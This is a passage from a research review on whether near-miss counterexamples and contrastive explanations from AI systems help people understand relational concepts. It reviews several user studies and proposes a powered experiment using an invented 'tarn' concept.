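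The two sentences differ in more than distance. The one about Mat is longer, has a clause inside a clause, and concerns who *Ian's* grandfather is, although Kate asked about her own. Participants may have rejected it because it was hard to read or off topic. The pictures of arches avoid this problem, and the preference for the near miss was somewhat weaker for them.

Participants were also judging explanations meant for somebody else. As adults, they already knew what a grandfather is, and they had seen the arches and the counterexamples before they rated any explanation. Their answers show what they would say to Kate or to a child, which is closer to a teacher's opinion than to a learner's experience. That opinion is useful, but teachers can be wrong about what confuses a beginner.

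Rabold and colleagues suggest, based on the ratings, that near misses can help people avoid false positives (cases they wrongly accept as members). This remains a hypothesis because nobody in the survey had to classify a new case.

### Later studies of preference

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with the same four types. In the closest later work on near misses, Finzel and colleagues measured how long the explanations were but did not ask people which they preferred.

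The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sieger, Heindorf and colleagues, 2023), in which 72 people rated counterfactual explanations from an imaginary AI that classified animals and members of a family. A typical explanation was that the AI would not have called an animal a turtle if the animal had lacked scales. For each of six family concepts, including grandfather, people rated an explanation that changed the person's relatives as more helpful than one that changed the person's gender.

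This seems to conflict with the first survey, where the favourite counterexample, Jodie, differs from Ian in gender. Both results can be right because they involve different foils. A grandfather differs from a grandmother in gender, but from a man without grandchildren in his relatives. Sieger and colleagues suspect that people prefer explanations that mention uncommon features. About half of any family is male, so Ian's gender does little to distinguish him. GeNME would not find a man without grandchildren using the filters in the family example, because they reverse the parent links and never remove them. A designer who relies on its top result could therefore miss the contrast that people find more helpful.

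Sieger and colleagues also tested whether a measure of distance could predict the ratings. Their program selects the counterfactuals that need the fewest changes, then gives priority to those that resemble existing non-members. For the four family concepts they ran it on, it always picked the explanation that people rated as helpful. For the animals, it picked only 3 of the 10 explanations that people rated as helpful. Distance alone evidently predicts preference poorly when there are more than two options.

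People do not always prefer contrastive explanations to full ones. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) asked 104 people to compare full explanations of a machine's action with shorter, contrastive ones that gave only the reason it had not done something else. Three scenarios involved a pancake-making robot and three involved a search-and-rescue drone. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

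One of the scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation suggests why they did. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation gave the reason it had not tossed the pancake instead. It therefore left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, which was what anyone wondering about the timing needed to know. Near misses carry the same risk, because the nearest counterexample may answer a question the reader did not ask.

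Winikoff also found that participants who had seen contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than those who had seen full explanations, although they did not rate the explanations as any better.

People who have done a task may prefer different explanations from people who have only read a cover story about it. For *In the Heart of the Beholder*, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had repaired ontologies with two kinds of help, counterexamples and suggestions of what to add. Ten preferred the suggestions and six preferred the counterexamples, but most found either kind better than no help.

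A more serious worry is that people may be satisfied with explanations that contain nothing useful. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best age for claiming a US state pension in a series of invented cases. An AI gave one group reasons, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. It gave another group empty explanations, such as that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits. A third group received no explanations. The first two groups were equally satisfied with the AI, but on later cases the group given reasons was off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the group given empty explanations.

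Each of those participants saw only one kind of explanation. If they had been choosing between kinds, many would probably have noticed that the empty explanation gave no reason. The pairwise choices in the grandfather and arch survey are therefore harder to dismiss than a satisfaction score, but they still show only which explanations people think will help.

### Using near misses in a design

For designers, the clearest result is that a near miss should not replace a rule or an example. People preferred it to a rule or an example in only about 6% of comparisons for "grandfather" and 14% for "arch". It works better as an addition, especially when the reader wants to know what the concept excludes.

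If a picture can show the concept, the survey results support putting a near miss beside a picture of a member. For a concept like "grandfather", the rule and the example should come first, and the near miss can follow. A system could also show the near miss only when the reader asks why some other case does not belong.

Even this advice goes a little beyond the data, because participants chose between single explanations and between combinations, but never between a rule alone and the same rule with a near miss. They also never saw a rule, an example and a near miss together. Some might have found the extra sentence about Jodie unnecessary. A designer could test this by showing users both versions, preferably for several unfamiliar concepts.

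## Testing whether people understand better

People can like an explanation and learn nothing from it, so a test of understanding has to measure what they can do after reading it. The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed such a standard in 1988. He called a learning system *weak* if its predictions improve with more data. A *strong* system also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. An *ultra-strong* one can teach its rule to people, who then do better than people who have studied only the training data.

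Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, made the third standard measurable. They borrowed the idea of a school reading test, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. Participants study a rule briefly and then classify new cases, and their average accuracy measures how comprehensible the rule is. The effect of an explanation is then a subtraction:

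effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying only the examples

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, call an explanation beneficial if this number is positive and harmful if it is negative. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same kind of subtraction for people who make decisions with an AI's help.

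### What to measure

Understanding a concept and understanding a system are different abilities. Suppose a system has wrongly learned that a grandfather must be a father's father, and Alan is the father of Kate's mother. Someone who understands the concept will accept Alan as Kate's grandfather, while someone who understands the system will predict that it rejects him.

People also need to recognize examples that don't belong to the concept, and Rabold and colleagues expected near misses to help with this. If an AI helps people with a task they will later have to do alone, they must also be able to decide well without it.

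Asking people how well they understand is a poor substitute for any of these. Winikoff measured how effective explanations were by trust, self-rated understanding and belief that the machine had acted correctly. In two of the six scenarios, people who had received no explanation were more confident that the machine was right than people who had received a full one. The machine was right, but the people without an explanation are very unlikely to have understood it better.

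It also helps to test people before they see any explanation. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, the group that received reasons ended with a smaller error than the group without explanations (2.52 years against 2.87), but its error was already smaller during practice (2.95 against 3.23). The reasons may have already helped by then, or the group may have been better from the start, and we can't tell which from the practice scores.

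### Reading a learned rule

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 cognitive science students four logical rules about families, including the one for "grandfather". The rules used the meaningless name `p` for the concept. Students answered seven questions about each rule and tried to give `p` a proper name. The 28 who recognised "grandfather" averaged 6.68 out of 7, and the 46 who gave a wrong name averaged 5.15.

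Many students could therefore apply the rule fairly well without recognising what it meant. Those who did recognise it could answer from what they already knew about families, so a familiar concept is a bad choice for testing an explanation.

The second experiment therefore disguised "grandparent" as a made-up chemistry problem about which substances react and give off heat. An ILP system called Metagol had learned the rules from a few positive and negative examples. Of 43 students, 22 first saw only the examples, tried to work out the rule and took a seven-question test. They then read Metagol's rules and took a second test with equivalent questions. The other 21 did an unrelated task, read the rules and took only the second test.

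| Group | Score from examples alone | Score after reading the rules |
|---|---|---|
| tried to find the rule first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| did an unrelated task first | – | 4.33 |

Only one student found the correct rule unaided, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The first group took two tests, so part of its improvement could have come from practice. The second group had no such practice and still scored 2.57 points more than the first group did from examples alone. That is about 1.15 standard deviations, a very large effect.

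The examples-only score is suspiciously low, though. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held between two things, and guessing on those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. Many students had presumably given up. The experiment compared a clear rule with examples that almost nobody could work out, and an explanation would probably help less with a concept that people can partly work out on their own. All the students also knew Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in.

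Some of the wrong rules that students wrote were too specific and excluded positive examples, while others were too general and included negative ones. A near miss could have corrected only the rules that were too general, and nobody in the experiment saw a near miss alongside the learned rule.

### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether people could learn to win a game from explanations of a learned strategy. They began with noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect in three groups. Most adults already played too well to improve, while the amount of information overwhelmed the middle-school pupils.

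They then disguised noughts and crosses as the *Island Game*, in which nine territories lie on three islands and carry symbols for resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The structure is the same, but the new layout makes it hard to recognise.

The study recruited 90 people online. They chose moves in 15 positions before training and in 15 rotated or mirrored versions of those positions afterwards. During training, they chose between two moves in each of nine positions and learned which was right. One group also read explanations based on the learned rules, with the reasons for the right move in green and a contrast with the wrong move in red. The main analysis covers the 58 people whose starting scores were close to average, 29 in each group.

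The result depended on how many moves away the win was:

- **One move:** the explanations made no difference.
- **Two moves:** people with explanations did better than people without (p = 0.028).
- **Three moves:** people with explanations did worse after reading them (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern by a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first is that applying the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem directly. A player who can win at once needs only to look for the winning move, so the rule saves no work. For a win in two moves, the rule offers a shortcut, which is to make two lines that each need one more territory while leaving the opponent with no such line.

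The second limit is that the rule must be small enough to learn. They estimate the number of possible rules that a learner has to search through as

*m*^*n* · *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

where *n* is the number of clauses in the rule, *m* the number of templates for a clause, *p* the number of relations and *j* the largest number of conditions in a clause. With four templates, two relations and two conditions, a rule of two clauses gives 1,024 possibilities and one of four clauses gives about a million. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, which gives about 34 billion.

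From their written descriptions of their strategies, the online participants seemed able to manage about two clauses and a small group of students about four. These estimates come from the same experiment as the scores, so the harm at three moves fits the theory but is not an independent test of it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a later paper on teaching people in stages, keeps both limits.

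The grandfather rule has only one clause and three conditions, so it is well within the second limit. The first limit is a bigger problem for near misses, because a counterexample saves no work for a reader who can already apply the rule. We cannot tell from the Island Game whether contrasts help, because the same people received both the rule and the contrast with the wrong move.

In a more recent trial, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used explanations written by language models to teach people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that divides them one and seven gives 0.54 bits. Scoring by information gain gives partial credit for a decent choice, whereas counting right answers would not.

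One group practised without explanations, one read explanations written by language models, and one read short explanations written by experts. All the groups then solved five problems about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list, and the same strategy works for all three kinds of problem.

The generated explanations gave no advantage over practice alone, while the short expert ones helped people who had started with higher scores. Yet language models acting as judges had preferred explanations from the same pipeline to handwritten templates that had helped people in earlier studies. Some of the top-rated explanations made the critical error of ignoring how the circuit was connected, and the researchers had to remove them by hand. The models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may well write better explanations, but studies with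 people are still needed to test whether people learn from them.

### Counterexamples to a missing conclusion

Borgwardt and colleagues ran a controlled test of counterexamples in a different sense of the word. Their counterexample is a situation in which all the given statements are true and the expected conclusion is false. Suppose a knowledge base lists the ingredients of a pizza Margherita, which are all vegetarian, and includes the rule that a vegetarian product has only vegetarian ingredients. It does not follow that a Margherita is vegetarian, because nothing rules out further ingredients. A Margherita with added ham would be a counterexample. Abduction would instead add the statement that a Margherita has no other ingredients.

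Computer science students saw three such missing conclusions, with a counterexample, an abductive explanation or no explanation. After each one, they decided which of several similar statements followed. The maximum score was 24.

| Group | Students | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 18 | 21.17 | 2.36 |
| counterexample | 24 | 21.54 | 2.38 |
| abduction | 21 | 20.81 | 3.87 |

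The differences were far from significant (p = 0.73), but the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of ordinary size. One reason is a *ceiling effect*, which occurs when a test is so easy that good and very good performers get nearly the same score. Students without an explanation were already within 2.83 points of the maximum, and every group included someone with full marks.

The other reason is the number of participants. The *power* of an experiment is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people have that chance only if the true difference, in standard deviations, is at least about

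2.8 · √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Borgwardt and colleagues had planned for 158 students but got 63. With groups of 18 and 24, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.87 standard deviations, or about 2.1 points. To have an effect that large, counterexamples would have had to remove nearly three-quarters of the errors that students made without help.

The measured difference between counterexamples and no explanation was 0.13 standard deviations. Because the groups were so small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about half a standard deviation worse to three-quarters of one better. The study therefore gives no good evidence on whether counterexamples work.

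In the 18 interviews, ten people preferred abduction and six preferred counterexamples, but this does not settle the matter either. The task may have favoured abduction, because people had to repair an ontology so that a missing conclusion would follow. Abduction suggests what to add, whereas a counterexample shows only what is wrong.

Another of their experiments shows how a test can fail to measure understanding. The researchers asked people to study a proof and fill in the blanks in a text about it. Later interviews showed that a person could pass by following the wording of the text, without looking at the proof.

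### Contrasting with a likely choice

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 participants after exclusions. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues asked them to choose the best of seven forms of exercise for an imaginary person. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The best choice for her is Pilates, but many people would choose resistance training.

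Participants made five choices alone, then 14 with or without an AI's help, then five more alone. The last five measure what they had learned. There were five versions of the middle part:

- no AI
- the AI's choice with the reasons for it
- the AI's choice contrasted with the one that a separate model predicted most people would make
- the AI's choice contrasted with a random one
- the AI's choice contrasted with the participant's own first answer

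In the third version, people read that resistance training may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The explanation left out everything the two exercises had in common. The table gives accuracy on the last five choices, adjusted for accuracy on the first five, and the gain in standard deviations over the group without AI.

| Middle part | Later accuracy | Gain over no AI |
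|---|---|---|
| contrast with predicted choice | 47% | 0.65 |
| contrast with own first answer | 43% | 0.47 |
| contrast with random choice | 41% | 0.40 |
| reasons only | 39% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| no AI | 32% | – |

The gains over the group without AI may be slightly overstated, because the researchers excluded people with less than 20% accuracy from the groups that had AI help but apparently not from the group that had none. Comparisons among the AI groups avoid this problem. In those comparisons, the contrast with a predicted choice beat reasons alone by 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.02), which is eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five.

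The comparison between the predicted and the random foil is more useful for deciding how to choose a counterexample, because both groups read contrastive explanations in the same format. The group given the predicted foil did better by 0.26 standard deviations, but the p-value was 0.09, so the evidence that the choice of foil matters is only suggestive. A random exercise was often a reasonable foil too, which would have made the difference smaller. The result is consistent with the idea that a contrast teaches most when it corrects a mistake the reader was about to make.

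No kind of contrast stopped people from following bad advice. When the AI suggested the wrong exercise, people in all four AI groups accepted it 53% to 60% of the time. They chose the right exercise only 14% of the time on those tasks, compared with 29% for people without AI. The foil was an even worse choice in these cases, so the contrast made the bad advice look good.

How competent people felt was almost uncorrelated with how much they had learned (0.01). A survey of participants would therefore have missed the main result. Participants made their final choices straight after the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the gains lasted.

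### Close and plausible counterfactuals

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, came closer to comparing near and far counterexamples. Participants played an online game in which they had to find out which plants to feed a group of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves of each of five plants. The aliens multiplied faster with more of plant 2, but only if the diet also included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

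After every second round, the game showed each player a better choice than the ones they had just made. One group saw the smallest change to their own choice that would have improved the result. The other group saw the closest better choice that appeared in the model's training data. This restriction keeps the suggestion realistic but usually makes it more distant from the player's choice. The difference between the two kinds of suggestion is much like the difference between generating a counterexample and selecting one from the records.

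The researchers analysed 74 of their 100 participants. The 40 who had seen the closest changes ended up with more aliens than the 34 who had seen the realistic suggestions, which the researchers had expected to work better. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures. The groups did not differ significantly over the game as a whole (p = 0.11). The paper also seems to have swapped the test statistics for the last two rounds. If they are swapped back, the difference in round 12 would still be significant after correcting for testing 12 rounds, but the difference in round 11 would not. And because each round multiplies the aliens left from the round before, the final number of aliens reflects earlier luck as well as what a player knows at the end.

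The two groups rated the suggestions about equally helpful, at 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. When asked which plants mattered, the better-performing group classified an average of 2.85 of the five correctly, not significantly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The other group averaged 3.21, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Players evidently could make good choices without being able to state the rule, so researchers who only ask people to explain the concept may miss part of what those people have learned.

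Kuhl and colleagues had no group without explanations, but *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) used the same game to compare the closest suggestions with no explanations, and found that the suggestions helped.

A study of images seems to suggest the opposite. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to edit images that an AI had misclassified so as to explain the mistake. People made larger edits than were needed to change the AI's answer, bringing each image closer to a typical member of the other class. The two results need not conflict, because an invisible change to some pixels can alter a network's answer, whereas players of the alien game could count the leaves.

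People in that study produced explanations and did not learn from them. Delaney and colleagues also cite a survey that found only about 7% of papers on counterfactual methods had compared competing methods in user tests.

### Which of these tests involve relations

The experiments differ in whether people had to learn about relations, and in what kind of contrast they saw:

| Test | What people had to do | Relational? | Contrasts compared |
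|---|---|---|---|
| Muggleton and colleagues | apply a disguised grandparent rule | yes | none |
| Ai and colleagues (Island Game) | find winning moves | yes | none: the wrong move always came with the rule |
| Ai and colleagues (circuits) | choose the most informative test | yes | none |
| Borgwardt and colleagues | decide what follows from statements | partly | counterexample, abduction, nothing |
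| Exercise choices | match an exercise to a person | no | predicted, own and random choice |
| Kuhl and colleagues | choose amounts of five plants | no | closest and realistic |

The pizza statements use relations such as "has ingredient", but the students judged whether conclusions followed, not whether a case belonged to a concept. People can choose an exercise by comparing two short lists of attributes, such as goals and preferred setting, even though the choice looks relational because the person and the exercise have to suit each other.

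Both experiments that varied how well the contrast fitted the reader's own choice used attributes. The three clearly relational experiments did not compare one counterexample with another. The Bongard experiments did compare similar and dissimilar scenes for relational concepts, but their participants had to discover the rule themselves, whereas an explainer like GeNME can state it. None of these studies tested whether a near miss adds anything for a reader who already has the rule.

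### A study to compare near and far misses

A study could test this with three groups. Each would read the rule for an unfamiliar concept and see one member of it. The first group would see nothing more, the second would also see a near miss, and the third would also see a far miss. If only the last two groups saw a member, any advantage they had over the first might come from the member rather than the counterexample.

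The concept should have the structure of a familiar one without its meaning. For instance, participants could learn about an invented network of workshops:

*Workshop A is a "tarn" of workshop B if A has a licence, A supplies some workshop C, and C supplies B.*

This rule has the same structure as the grandfather rule. In the reference case, Oda has a licence and supplies Pell, which supplies Rusk. The near miss is Ivo, which also supplies Pell but has no licence. The far miss is Ivo and Senn, which have no supply links. Both counterexamples lack the licence, but the far miss also breaks other conditions.

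Other participants should see near misses that break a different condition, such as a chain that runs the wrong way. The study also needs several invented concepts, some of them spatial, because a result for one pair of counterexamples might depend on those two cases, which was a weakness of the survey of preferences.

All the counterexamples should appear in the same format and for the same length of time, with only the label "not a tarn". Telling participants that Ivo has no licence would reveal the important difference in both the near and far counterexamples, which could hide any advantage of the near miss. A later study could add this kind of explanation, since real systems would probably include one.

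**The test cases.** Most should lie close to the boundary of the concept, because nearly everyone will reject two unconnected workshops:

| Case | Tarn? | A wrong answer is a |
|---|---|---|
| licensed, two links, through an unlicensed workshop | yes | false exclusion |
| licensed, two links, and also supplies B directly | yes | false exclusion |
| unlicensed, two links | no | false inclusion |
| licensed, one link only | no | false inclusion |
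| licensed, two links in the wrong direction | no | false inclusion |

Accepting an outsider and rejecting a member are different errors and need separate scores. On a test with 12 members and 12 outsiders, someone who accepts every member and half of the outsiders gets 18 out of 24. Someone who rejects every outsider and half of the members gets the same score, but the first person's idea of the concept is too broad and the second's is too narrow.

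Separate scores also reveal whether a counterexample has merely made people cautious. Suppose people who see only the rule accept 90% of members and 40% of outsiders, while people who also see a near miss accept 75% and 20%. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 77.5%, which looks like better understanding. Psychologists measure the ability to tell two kinds of case apart with

*d*′ = *z*(share of members accepted) − *z*(share of outsiders accepted)

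where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Here *d*′ is 1.53 for the first group and 1.52 for the second. The near miss has made people say "no" more often without making them any better at telling a tarn from an outsider.

The analysis should also separate outsiders that fail for the same reason as the counterexample shown from outsiders that fail for other reasons. If people who saw unlicensed Ivo improve only on unlicensed workshops, they have learned one condition better. If they also spot chains in the wrong direction better, the near miss probably led them to read the whole rule more carefully.

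A small pilot with the rule alone would show whether the test is too easy. Average scores between about 60% and 80% would leave room for improvement. The pilot would also show which mistakes people make. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends piloting without explanations for a similar reason, so that designers can choose explanations that supply what people lack. A few people should take the test without seeing the rule, to check that they can't guess the answers from the wording.

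Every participant should take one test straight after the explanation and another a week later, with new cases and without the rule in front of them. Someone who can apply a rule they have just read may forget half of its conditions within a week. A near miss might help people remember those conditions even if it makes no difference on the first test.

About 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two groups, by the formula used for the pizza experiment (2.8 · √(2/250) = 0.25). If scores on a 24-point test have a standard deviation of four, that difference is one more correct answer.

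This assumes that the researchers name one main comparison in advance, presumably between false inclusions after a near miss and after a far miss. To test all three pairs of groups with a standard correction, they would need about 335 people in each group. The exercise experiment recruited 800 people to keep 628 after exclusions. At that rate, the tarn study would need to recruit about 960 to keep 750, plus more to replace those who don't return after a week.

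With groups of this size, the margin of error would be about 0.18 standard deviations either way, so even finding no difference would be useful. If near and far misses reduce false inclusions equally, and both do better than the rule alone, a designer can use whichever is easier to find. If neither improves on the rule alone, the system can leave counterexamples out unless the reader asks for one. If near misses reduce false inclusions the most but cause more false exclusions, the system should show a second, unusual member of the concept beside them.
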